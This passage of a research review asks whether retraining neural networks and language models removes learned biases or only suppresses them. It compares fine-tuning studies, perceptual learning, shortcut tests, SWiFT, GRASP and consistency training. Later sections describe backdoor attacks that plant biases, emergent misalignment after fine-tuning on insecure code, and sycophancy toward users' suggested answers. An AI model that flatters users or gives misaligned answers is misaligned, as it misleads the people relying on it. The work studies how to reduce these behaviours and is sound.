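Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 2 × x1 + 2 × x2, and that pretraining has produced the feature x1 + x2, which the final layer multiplies by 1. All the training examples have x2 = 0. Linear probing raises the multiplier to 2, which makes the network right on every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps raises both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x1 to about 1.41. Their product is 2, so the network is right on the training examples. But the feature's weight on x2 is still 1, so the network answers about 1.41 instead of 2 on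 (0, 1).

Kumar and colleagues tested this idea with image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. In one, the networks learned to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and the test used brown bears and polar bears.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
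| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The makers of the other two had tried to match the original data closely. Most of the average gap comes from three sets, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. On the remaining five, it led by 2 to 6 points.

Stopping the training earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing with its stopping point chosen the same way. Fine-tuning after linear probing worked better, as their theory suggests, because the final layer then starts close to a good solution and training changes the features less.

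The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly. Real pictures of different bears overlap heavily, so few of them are likely to be nearly orthogonal to the training set.

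The result also depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted animal pictures, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning might also do better when a bias is already in the features, since a new final layer can only reweight what the features contain. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy, not the direction of errors, so their experiments do not show whether any particular bias survived.

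### Reweighting and changed signals in human learning

A similar distinction divides theories of perceptual learning. In the reweighting account, whose leading proponents include Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu, training changes how strongly each sensory cell influences the decision, as in linear probing, but not how the cell responds to a stimulus. In the rival account, training changes the sensory signals themselves. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex might come to respond to a narrower range of orientations.

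*The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning* (Petrov, Dosher and Lu, 2005) argues that changes in early sensory signals seem "neither functionally necessary nor implied" by the evidence. Part of that evidence is an experiment from *A Computational Model of Perceptual Learning through Incremental Channel Re-weighting* (Petrov, Dosher and Lu, 2003), in which thirteen people judged the tilt of striped patches in two kinds of visual noise, over 9,600 trials with feedback. Learning was partly specific to the noise, and performance suffered whenever the noise changed. A model that altered only the weights reproduced this pattern. It used a Hebbian rule rather than gradient descent, strengthening a connection when the units at both ends were active together.

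The model is direct evidence that learning can depend on a target's surroundings without any change in sensory signals. *Perceptual Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, still lists a lack of transfer as one sign of a perceptual change. Whether learning reweights sensory signals or changes the signals themselves, a correction for a bias learned with one surround may fail with another. The new surround may activate signals whose weights training never adjusted or, on the second account, cells that training never altered.

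The accounts' predictions differ more clearly for a new judgment of the same figure. If training has changed the signals, the bias should change in every judgment that relies on them, but if it has changed only the weights for one judgment, the bias should survive in others. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* uses this reasoning to argue that training changes the signals, because learning to categorise faces also affects unrelated tasks.

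The prediction is less definite when two judgments share connections. *Selective transfer of perceptual learning in parafoveal second-order motion* notes that, under reweighting, transfer between two tasks depends on how much their connections overlap and how compatible those connections are. This could accommodate the transfer that Webb and colleagues found between tasks when both involved judgments along the same spatial axis.

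Reweighting can do more than suppress an error on the trained inputs. If the weight on the surround falls to zero, as in the two-weight learner, the error disappears from the trained judgment for every surround. But the signals remain distorted and could cause errors in a different judgment.

### What current data can decide

Few experiments have tracked a bias closely enough to compare the accounts. In *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning*, Laamerad, Awada and colleagues (2024) had 56 people judge whether a cloud of dots was expanding or contracting. The participants trained at home for nine days with feedback, in three groups that saw the dots for different lengths of time. Negative values in the table mean a bias towards "contracting".

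| Viewing time | People | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 20 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| 350 ms | 19 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| 500 ms | 17 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

Laamerad and colleagues attribute the results to a shift in the decision boundary. In the brain area they modelled, most cells prefer expansion. A person who adds up the cells' responses and answers "expanding" above a certain total does well at one stimulus strength, but the same boundary is too high for weaker motion and too low for stronger motion. Their simulation of this strategy reproduced the human biases. A simulation that also adjusted the weight of each cell lost its bias in all three conditions.

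This is evidence against perfect reweighting, but weaker evidence against reweighting in general. The simulated learner with adjustable weights reached 100% accuracy, which people did not, so a slower or incomplete version might have kept some bias. The three groups may also have learned much the same thing. Their biases all moved in the same direction, by 0.12, 0.16 and 0.28, and separate tests of each group do not establish that these changes differ. Laamerad and colleagues also found that changing the strength of the sensory responses fitted the data, so even a reversed bias could not show whether training had changed the boundary or the signals.

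Brain recordings give more direct evidence, though mostly about sensitivity. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models* (Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues, 2025) examined artificial networks, brain scans of 22 people and recordings from two monkeys. After training, the average responses to the two stimuli were no farther apart, but the responses varied less from trial to trial. This mechanism alone would reduce scatter but leave a bias intact. The average responses also changed in other ways, but the experiments did not test whether these changes could correct an illusion.

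Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex* that training mice made responses to two orientations more compact and easier to separate. This supports the view that training changes signals early in visual processing. However, they compared trained mice with untrained mice that only watched the stimuli, so some of the difference could come from attention or engagement in the task. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* cites evidence for a later change. In monkeys, motion training was accompanied by changes in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps turn sensory signals into decisions.

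As recently as June 2026, *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* described the location of learning as a central debate. Both accounts could be right, and Dosher (2020) accepts that some learning may combine the two. Current data do not show which account better explains the loss of an illusion. The eye movements that Szpiro and colleagues measured favour the account in which signals change, but the bias grew in that experiment, and people may lose a bias in a different way.

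## Neural networks retrained on known shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A network that relies on one makes systematic errors on inputs where the feature predicts the wrong answer. Researchers who plant a shortcut, or build a test set around one they suspect, can check whether the network still uses it after retraining. Kumar and colleagues could not check this for a particular rule.

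### Fine-tuning over a known ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on one task, fine-tuned them on a related task, and then checked whether they still had the original ability. In the counting task, a model first learned to count the letter a in a string and was then fine-tuned to count the letter b. To plant a shortcut, the researchers chose fine-tuning strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a.

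A model that can count a's gets all these strings right by adding 1. It correctly answers 13 for a string with 12 a's and 13 b's, but it also answers 13 for a string with 12 a's and 5 b's, which is 8 too many. The maximum-element task has the same structure. The model can already find the letter at one rank in a string, such as the fifth largest, and has to learn to find the letter at another rank. In the strings with the shortcut, the two letters are always the same distance apart in the alphabet.

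Some of the models came from Tracr, a tool that translates a simple program directly into the weights of a Transformer, so that the model has the ability without any training. The others, with about 3 million weights each, learned five counting and locating tasks from strings that an artificial grammar had produced. For these models, Jain and colleagues varied three conditions:

- how often the counting questions in pretraining asked about b (0.1%, 10% or 30% of the time)
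- how many of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut (none, 50%, 80% or all)
- the learning rate in fine-tuning (a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining, although the values in their appendix are lower still).

What a model had learned in pretraining affected whether it picked up the shortcut. If b had been rare in pretraining, the models learned to count it whether or not a string contained the shortcut, but only at the larger learning rate and only if some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the shortcut. Otherwise they did well only on test strings that contained it. If b had been more common, they learned to count it properly even when 80% of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

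### Whether the original ability survived

Many of the fine-tuned models could no longer count a's correctly, especially if b's had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut was reliable. Jain and colleagues tested in several ways whether these models had lost the ability or only stopped showing it.

They first deleted the few neurons that, according to the gradient, most hindered counting a. In models fine-tuned at the smaller learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and accuracy on b fell. They call such a small, local change over an intact ability a wrapper. They needed the correct counts of a to choose the neurons, so the deletion was itself a slight correction towards the old task. But deleting a handful of neurons is unlikely to teach a network to count, so most of the ability had probably survived the fine-tuning.

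They also used probing, which involves training a simple linear classifier to predict information from a network's internal activity. In most conditions, the classifier could predict the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. This shows that the models still computed the number, although it may no longer have affected their answers.

Finally, they trained the models to count *a* again, which corresponds to the test for savings in people. A model that can already count one letter has a head start on learning another, so they compared the fine-tuned models with one that had learned to count *b* and had never counted *a*. The comparison model needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the larger learning rate. The fine-tuned models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if it had been rare.

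The fine-tuning data in these experiments did not require a model to stop counting a's. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained models to report the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. The ability to count a's still returned faster in these models than in the comparison models.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a fine-tuned model kept an ability when asked in a different way. During pretraining, three symbols all meant "count", but two appeared only in questions about the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using only the third symbol. When they used that symbol to ask for the number of a's, the model failed. When they used either of the other two, it answered perfectly, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to the third symbol, but the model could still use its ability to count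 a's when prompted with the others.

### Conditions under which the ability changed

In the models trained on the artificial grammar, the probe became less accurate when b had been rare in pretraining and the larger learning rate was used for fine-tuning. Relearning was also slowest when b had been rare, taking about two-thirds as many steps as the comparison model needed. The evidence that the original ability remained intact is therefore weakest in the conditions where the models' behaviour changed most.

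Jain and colleagues could see which letters the Tracr models attended to. Before fine-tuning, the models attended only to a, and they still did after fine-tuning at a small learning rate. At a larger rate, the attention pattern changed only if the fine-tuning strings did not contain the shortcut. When the strings did contain it, counting a and adding 1 already gave the right answers, so fine-tuning put little pressure on the model to learn another method. Similarly, in the linear example, more training inputs with x1 equal to x2 removed no more of the bias.

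Jain and colleagues studied low learning rates because practitioners usually fine-tune at rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than those used in pretraining. Their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters an ability applies to this kind of fine-tuning and may not hold for longer or more aggressive training. They cite two papers from 2023 and 2024 that reached similar conclusions in other settings.

The models were also tiny, and each task had one exact rule. The inherited ability was a useful skill rather than a bias, and a bias in a large language model may come from many overlapping habits. The experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning would suppress a bias without removing it if the bias is stored the same way as the ability to count, but they do not establish that biases are stored that way.

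To get closer to real language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models on short children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. They tried three ways of altering the fine-tuning data. Two left twists in 31% to 69% of the models' stories, so there was little suppression to test. The third, filtering with randomisation, reduced this to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained all the models on stories with twists.

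| Steps of training on twists | Fine-tuned at larger rate | Fine-tuned at smaller rate | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Twists came back faster in the models that had once learned to write them, but the percentages may be based on very few stories. All but one of the 28 values that Jain and colleagues report are multiples of 1/16, as would be expected if each value came from scoring 16 stories. In that case, 56% and 31% would mean nine stories and five. The prediction error, which is better evidence, dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

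### A shortcut based on shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied a shortcut that networks had learned from ordinary data. Natural language inference is the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network can get this right just by checking that the first sentence contains every word of the second. But the same rule wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" also implies "The actor paid the judge".

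The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not. A network could handle these pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

To expose the shortcut, they built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence patterns, with 1,000 examples of each. Word overlap gives the right answer for only half of the patterns. The four networks they tested included BERT, one of the best language models at the time, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, all four networks were nearly always right when the correct answer was "yes, it implies that". When the correct answer was "no", their accuracy was usually below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

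People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the biased networks, they made both kinds of error about equally often. Online workers scored 75% when the answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no".

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the HANS patterns, equal to about 8% of the original set. Three of the four did very well on HANS. The fourth, which ignores word order, still failed on patterns where order matters. BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%), but two of the other networks lost 3 to 6 points. They fine-tuned BERT afresh from its pretrained state and trained the others again, rather than correcting networks that already had the shortcut, so the experiment shows how to prevent the shortcut but provides less evidence about how to remove it.

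To check whether the networks had only memorised the 30 patterns, McCoy and colleagues left out six patterns at a time during training and tested the networks on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results.

| Pattern left out of training | Right answer | BERT trained on MNLI only | BERT trained on MNLI and other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | No | 0% | 100% |
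| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" → "The senator saw the actor" | No | 1% | 93% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | No | 2% | 10% |
| "The actor and the professor shouted" → "The professor shouted" | Yes | 98% | 38% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100% | 0% |

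The extra training transferred to some patterns. BERT went from always wrong to always right on sentences with subject and object swapped, although it had not trained on any such sentences. On other patterns, it made the old error about as often as before.

On the last three patterns in the table, the training made BERT worse. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "no" to every passive sentence, because most of the remaining training examples with passives had that answer. If so, BERT had replaced one shortcut with another that has the opposite bias, much as a learner who applies a constant counter-turn misjudges figures they used to judge correctly. A test containing only sentences where word overlap misleads would not have revealed this decline.

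McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another group's dataset of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Its vocabulary differs from that of HANS, which contains no comparisons. Training on HANS-like examples greatly improved BERT's score on the short sentences and modestly improved it on the long ones. The researchers suspect that sentence length made the difference, since most HANS sentences are short. The benefit therefore extended beyond the patterns in HANS, but how far it extended may have depended on sentence length, which is unrelated to the shortcut.

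### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A network may fail on a test set like HANS because its training data never ruled out the shortcut, or because it cannot learn what the test requires. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a way to tell these causes apart in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). They take a network that does well on an original dataset and badly on a challenge set, fine-tune it on a few examples from the challenge set, and test it again on both. The method is unrelated to inoculation prompting, a later technique for language models.

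They describe three outcomes. If the network now does well on both sets, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the challenge set has probably exposed a weakness in the network itself. If the score on the original set falls, the two sets may conflict, for instance because the challenge set has its own shortcut.

All three outcomes occurred in the experiments. One challenge set added the phrase "and false is not true" to sentences, because networks tend to treat a word like "not" as a sign of contradiction. Another added "and true is true", which reduces the share of words the two sentences have in common. For both sets, fine-tuning one network on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap and barely affected its score on the original test. Fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words, even in a version of the network that read individual characters.

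A set of questions about numbers produced the third outcome. One network closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the questions. For instance, when a question contained "more than" or "less than", the answer was nearly always "neutral".

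They saw a similar result on a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, a network had closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original test again fell. Because the misleading sentence always came last, the network could learn to ignore the end of the passage, and would then be wrong whenever the last sentence contained the answer.

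The bias may remain even when both scores are good. A network that has learned to ignore the exact phrase "and false is not true" would pass the test but might still treat "not" elsewhere as a sign of contradiction. The test cannot detect this because its examples contain the same added phrase as the fine-tuning examples. Liu and colleagues designed their method to find out why a challenge set is hard, and a closed gap is better evidence about that than about whether the bias is gone.

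*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the possibility that fine-tuning on a challenge set overfits the model to quirks of that set. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested a language model that answers questions about tables. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on altered examples of the same kind but worse on the original tests.

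### Training on one image distortion and testing on another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image classifiers that learn to cope with one distortion also cope with others. The distortions included blur, low contrast and several kinds of noise. The networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

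Ordinary classifiers did worse than people on most distortions, and the wrong answers they favoured depended on the distortion. With strong uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, one network answered "bottle" almost every time. With phase noise, it favoured "dog" or "bird". Training it to answer "bottle" less often would not have reduced its errors with phase noise.

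Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch on each distortion. Each network beat people on its own distortion, but training on one distortion did not generally help with others and sometimes made performance on them worse. The clearest example is salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which looks much like it to people. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

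Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks, each trained on eight distortions with one of the two kinds of noise left out, did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Varied practice can help perceptual learning transfer in people, but here the variation did not include whatever the two kinds of noise have in common.

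These networks never had a bias that training then removed. Geirhos and colleagues report the networks' accuracy but not which wrong answers they gave. Their results show that good performance on many distortions is weak evidence of good performance on a new one. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the same images and distortion-trained networks to study which categories people and networks confuse.

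### Shortcuts that remain in the features

Retraining can also change how a network uses its features without changing the features themselves. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Kirichenko and colleagues, describes retraining only the final layer. Suppose a network has learned to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them. Its final layer gives weight to features of both the bird and the background. If a developer retrains that layer on pictures in which the background does not predict the kind of bird, the layer relies less on the background.

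This works only if the network has already learned good features for the bird. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues found that even strongly biased networks learn the features they need to classify well. If so, much of the problem is how these networks weight those features.

Retraining the final layer, like reweighting in perceptual learning, can remove the error from the trained judgment while the network still represents the background. A new final layer trained on biased pictures could then relearn the shortcut, probably faster than at first because the background features are intact. If it did relearn faster, the shortcut would not count as removed.

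Developers often reuse pretrained features for a new task, and shortcuts may carry over with them. To test this, Salman and colleagues planted biases in pretraining data for *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They used backdoor attacks, which add a pattern to some training images so that the network associates it with a certain answer. They then fine-tuned the networks on a different task. Planting a few images could be enough for the bias to appear in the fine-tuned network. In some settings, it appeared even though they had explicitly removed the bias from the fine-tuning data. They also report that biases from naturally occurring features carry over to fine-tuned networks in many real-world settings.

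Clean fine-tuning data can therefore fail to remove a bias. If the pattern never appears in the new examples, it causes no errors for training to correct. In the linear example, training only on the clean input (1, 0) would change nothing, since the learner already answers it correctly.

### Correcting a biased network with SWiFT

Yan and colleagues try to change the network's features as well as its last layer. Their method, SWiFT, is for medical image classifiers that are less accurate for some groups of patients. For example, a network trained mostly on images of light skin may rely on skin tone when it diagnoses melanoma and be less accurate for patients with dark skin. Yan and colleagues define bias as a difference in error rates between groups, measured separately for patients with and without the disease.

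SWiFT starts from a network that is already biased and needs only a small extra dataset, at most a quarter of the size of the original training set in their experiments. This dataset contains equal numbers from each group. The method has three steps:

- For every weight, it estimates how much the weight contributes to the bias and how much to correct diagnosis.
- It fine-tunes the layers that produce the features, with larger changes to weights that mainly contribute to the bias and smaller changes to weights that matter for diagnosis.
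- It resets part of the final layer to erase what that layer learned about the biased features, and then trains the whole final layer again.

Yan and colleagues tested SWiFT on four sets of skin images and two sets of chest X-rays, with gender, skin tone and age as the sources of bias. They report that it reduced bias consistently, kept or improved diagnostic accuracy, and outperformed nine other methods. They also tested the networks under distribution shift.

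The SWiFT paper presents maps of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis as evidence that the networks used different features afterwards. In these examples, the network relied heavily on skin tone before SWiFT and mainly on the lesion after it. Equal error rates alone would be weaker evidence, because a network could use skin tone in two ways that cancel on average. The maps do not show whether the network still represents skin tone or how quickly it would start relying on skin tone again. Probing and retraining, as Jain and colleagues used them, could help answer those questions.

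### Preventing a new bias with GRASP

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present GRASP, a method for doing this, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They tested it on language models with up to 32 billion weights, about 10,000 times as many as in the models Jain and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar.

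One problem they address is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They explain it as a shortcut. Every training example demonstrates the task but also reads as if a malicious author wrote it. The examples don't show whether the model should learn the task or the malice, so it learns both.

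GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small added matrix in selected parts of the network. Each matrix turns patterns in its input into changes in its output. GRASP finds the input direction v and output direction u that are most strongly linked in each matrix. It then throws away this fine-tuned model and starts again from the original one. In the second round, it removes the part of each gradient g that would strengthen the link between v and u:

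new g = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ × uvᵀ

Here uvᵀ is the matrix that links the two directions, and ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of g and uvᵀ. The remaining gradient is orthogonal to uvᵀ.

The method assumes that the strongest link belongs to the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a malicious tone pushes the model in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes it in many directions. Let A be the average strength of the shortcut's push, M the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. They prove that, apart from sampling noise,

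overlap between the link found and the true shortcut ≥ 1 − 2M / (A√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the shortcut pushes ten times as hard as the task and the task is spread over 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.96. If the two push equally hard and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. The strongest link could then belong to the task, and blocking it would make the model worse at what it is supposed to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the link and judge whether it is worth blocking, so some human judgment remains even though the method needs no labelled examples of the shortcut.

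They report results from three experiments:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Result with GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32 billion weights) | Misaligned answers on general questions | No misaligned answers, with 98% of task performance kept |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion weights) | Misaligned answers on other topics | About a fifth as much misalignment, with task performance preserved |
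| Financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts | Political drift to the right on other topics | Less than half as much drift, with better financial advice |

The remaining effects in the last two experiments suggest that one link per matrix does not always capture everything the model learns. Training could also bypass the block, because some training methods, including Adam, rescale the step for each weight, and a rescaled step can reintroduce part of the blocked link.

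Unlike SWiFT, GRASP requires the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it cannot correct a biased model if that version is no longer available. It also differs from SWiFT in preserving, by design, whatever the model had already learned along the blocked link, which may be useful for legitimate tasks. A bias from pretraining, like those Salman and colleagues traced into fine-tuned networks, would therefore remain.

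## Language models trained against one bias and tested on others

A language model's answer to a factual question can change when the prompt contains a cue that should not matter, such as the user's guess. Researchers can add or remove a cue without changing the question, so they can train a model against one cue and measure how it responds to others, much as McCoy and colleagues withheld sentence patterns from BERT.

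### Training a model on its own uncued answers

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a multiple-choice question without a cue, reasoning step by step. They then add a cue that favours one option and fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning and answer to the cued question. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so if the model was wrong the first time, it is trained to repeat the mistake with the cue present.

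Their suite has nine biases and seven question-answering tasks. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo against one cue, in which the user suggests an answer, using 10,000 examples from three collections of questions, and tested it on other collections. For most biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. If a model chooses that answer 15% of the time without the cue and 38% with it, its bias rate is 23 percentage points. They also fine-tuned a control model on its own answers to questions without cues, because any further training might change the bias.

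| Cue | Before | Control | Trained against suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact draws attention to an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
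| Examples in which bets always turned out as the odds implied | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument supports a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

After training against suggested answers, the model's bias toward them fell by 86% on new tasks. The eight untrained biases fell by 37% on average, from 43 points to 27. The control model's average also fell, to 38 points, so part of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Compared with the control, training against suggested answers lowered the untrained biases by about 29%.

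None of the nine biases disappeared, so none meets the strict definition of removal. But a partial reduction rules out the narrowest kind of suppression, in which the correction applies only to the exact trained cue. Training may have weakened something that several biases share, such as a tendency to favour whichever option the prompt singles out, without changing their other causes. Or the model may have learned to ignore text that looks like an irrelevant hint, and may recognise some hints more easily than others.

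The variation across biases does not settle this. Like the trained cue, the inserted wrong answer presents an option as correct, yet its effect fell by only 26%. The effect of the black squares, which do not state that any option is correct, fell by 59%. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the variation, but they suggest explanations for the two weakest results. An argument can lead a model to copy faulty reasoning as well as favour an option, and the order of two options adds no text that a model could learn to ignore.

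Chua and colleagues had trained the model on 64 paraphrases of the cue. When they used a single wording instead, the untrained biases fell by only 20%. Variety during training helped the correction spread, as it sometimes does in perceptual learning. They also asked the same questions in ten different wordings, with no cue. The trained model's answers varied as much as the control's and slightly more than the original GPT-3.5's, so training had not made the model less sensitive to irrelevant features of a prompt in general.

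### The same method on later models

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied consistency training to four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that they had not used in training. All five models resisted suggested wrong answers more often after training. Their accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions did not fall, and in two of the larger models it rose by about two standard errors.

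These models learned from their own recent answers. When the researchers instead used old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets, the models generally ended up more sycophantic and less accurate, which helps explain why the method uses fresh answers. The test cue was again a user's suggestion, so the results extend Chua and colleagues' findings to newer models and new questions but provide little evidence about other biases.

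Irpan and colleagues' second method, activation consistency training, aims to make the model process the two prompts alike. It penalises differences between the model's internal activity on the cued prompt and its earlier activity on the clean one, but only over the text that both prompts share at the end. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's activity on cued prompts with its activity on clean ones, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change.

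The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but apparently in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that training on outputs increased the distance between the model's internal activity with and without the added text. A model can therefore learn to answer two prompts similarly while still processing them differently. But fine-tuning may have shifted the activity for reasons unrelated to the added text, so the larger distance does not prove that the text kept its old influence inside the network.

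Training transferred less well in a later test. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B to resist arguments for a wrong option. They then measured this bias and five untrained ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Chua and colleagues' method reduced the trained bias in both models, but it reduced the average of the untrained biases only in Llama. The average did not fall in GPT OSS mainly because the model became more likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as its own. That bias had fallen in the earlier test on GPT-3.5. Which biases improve may therefore depend on the model and the cue used in training.

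Imran and colleagues took one answer to each question with the cue and one without it, then counted the questions on which the model chose the cued option only when the cue was present. Random variation produces some of these switches. A model that chooses an option 20% of the time, with or without the cue, will switch towards it on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions and away from it equally often. The switch rate that remains after training is evidence of bias only if switches towards the cued option outnumber switches away from it, or if the rate is higher than chance would produce.

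### Overcorrection

If the cue favours a wrong answer in every training example, a model can do well by always rejecting the answer it favours. The model will then make new errors when a user is right. Always rejecting the favoured answer resembles the constant counter-turn in the tilt example.

The incentive to rule out the cued option exists even when the targets are the model's own answers. Suppose the model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without a cue and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. If the cue always names a wrong option, the target matches the cue only 10% of the time, so ruling out the cued option helps the model predict the target. If the cue names an option at random, the target matches it 25% of the time, as expected by chance, and the cue carries no information about the target.

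Chua and colleagues chose the cued option at random for this reason. Irpan and colleagues took their data and set-up from that experiment, but they describe the user as preferring an incorrect answer in training, and their test also used wrong suggestions. A model that had learned to reject suggestions would have scored very well on that test. Its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions would not have revealed this, because those questions contain no suggestions.

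*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. Its method, Epistemic Independence Training, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two-option questions with a bandwagon cue, such as a claim that 90% of people believe one option is better. The cue was always wrong in one version of the training and right half the time in the other. The table gives the share of answers on new subjects that stayed the same when the researchers added the cue.

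| Training | Unchanged when the cue is wrong | Unchanged when the cue is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 90.4% | +26.8 |
| Cue always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% | −13.0 |
| Cue right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% | +9.7 |

A model that ignored the cue would keep its answers equally often in both columns, so the difference would be zero. Since the model is usually right without a cue, a positive difference means the cue makes it more likely to choose the favoured option, and a negative difference means the cue makes it less likely to. Training on wrong cues alone reversed the bias, while balanced training reduced it by almost two-thirds without reversing it. Someone who tested only with wrong cues would have preferred training on wrong cues alone, because it scored higher on that test.

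To be uninformative, a cue should be right on one question in k, where k is the number of options. A cue that is right half the time is therefore uninformative only if there are two options. With four, it would be right twice as often as a random guess, and a model would gain by following it.

The reward matters as well as the balance of the data. Leaving out a small bonus for format, Wang and colleagues give these rewards:

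| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cue is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

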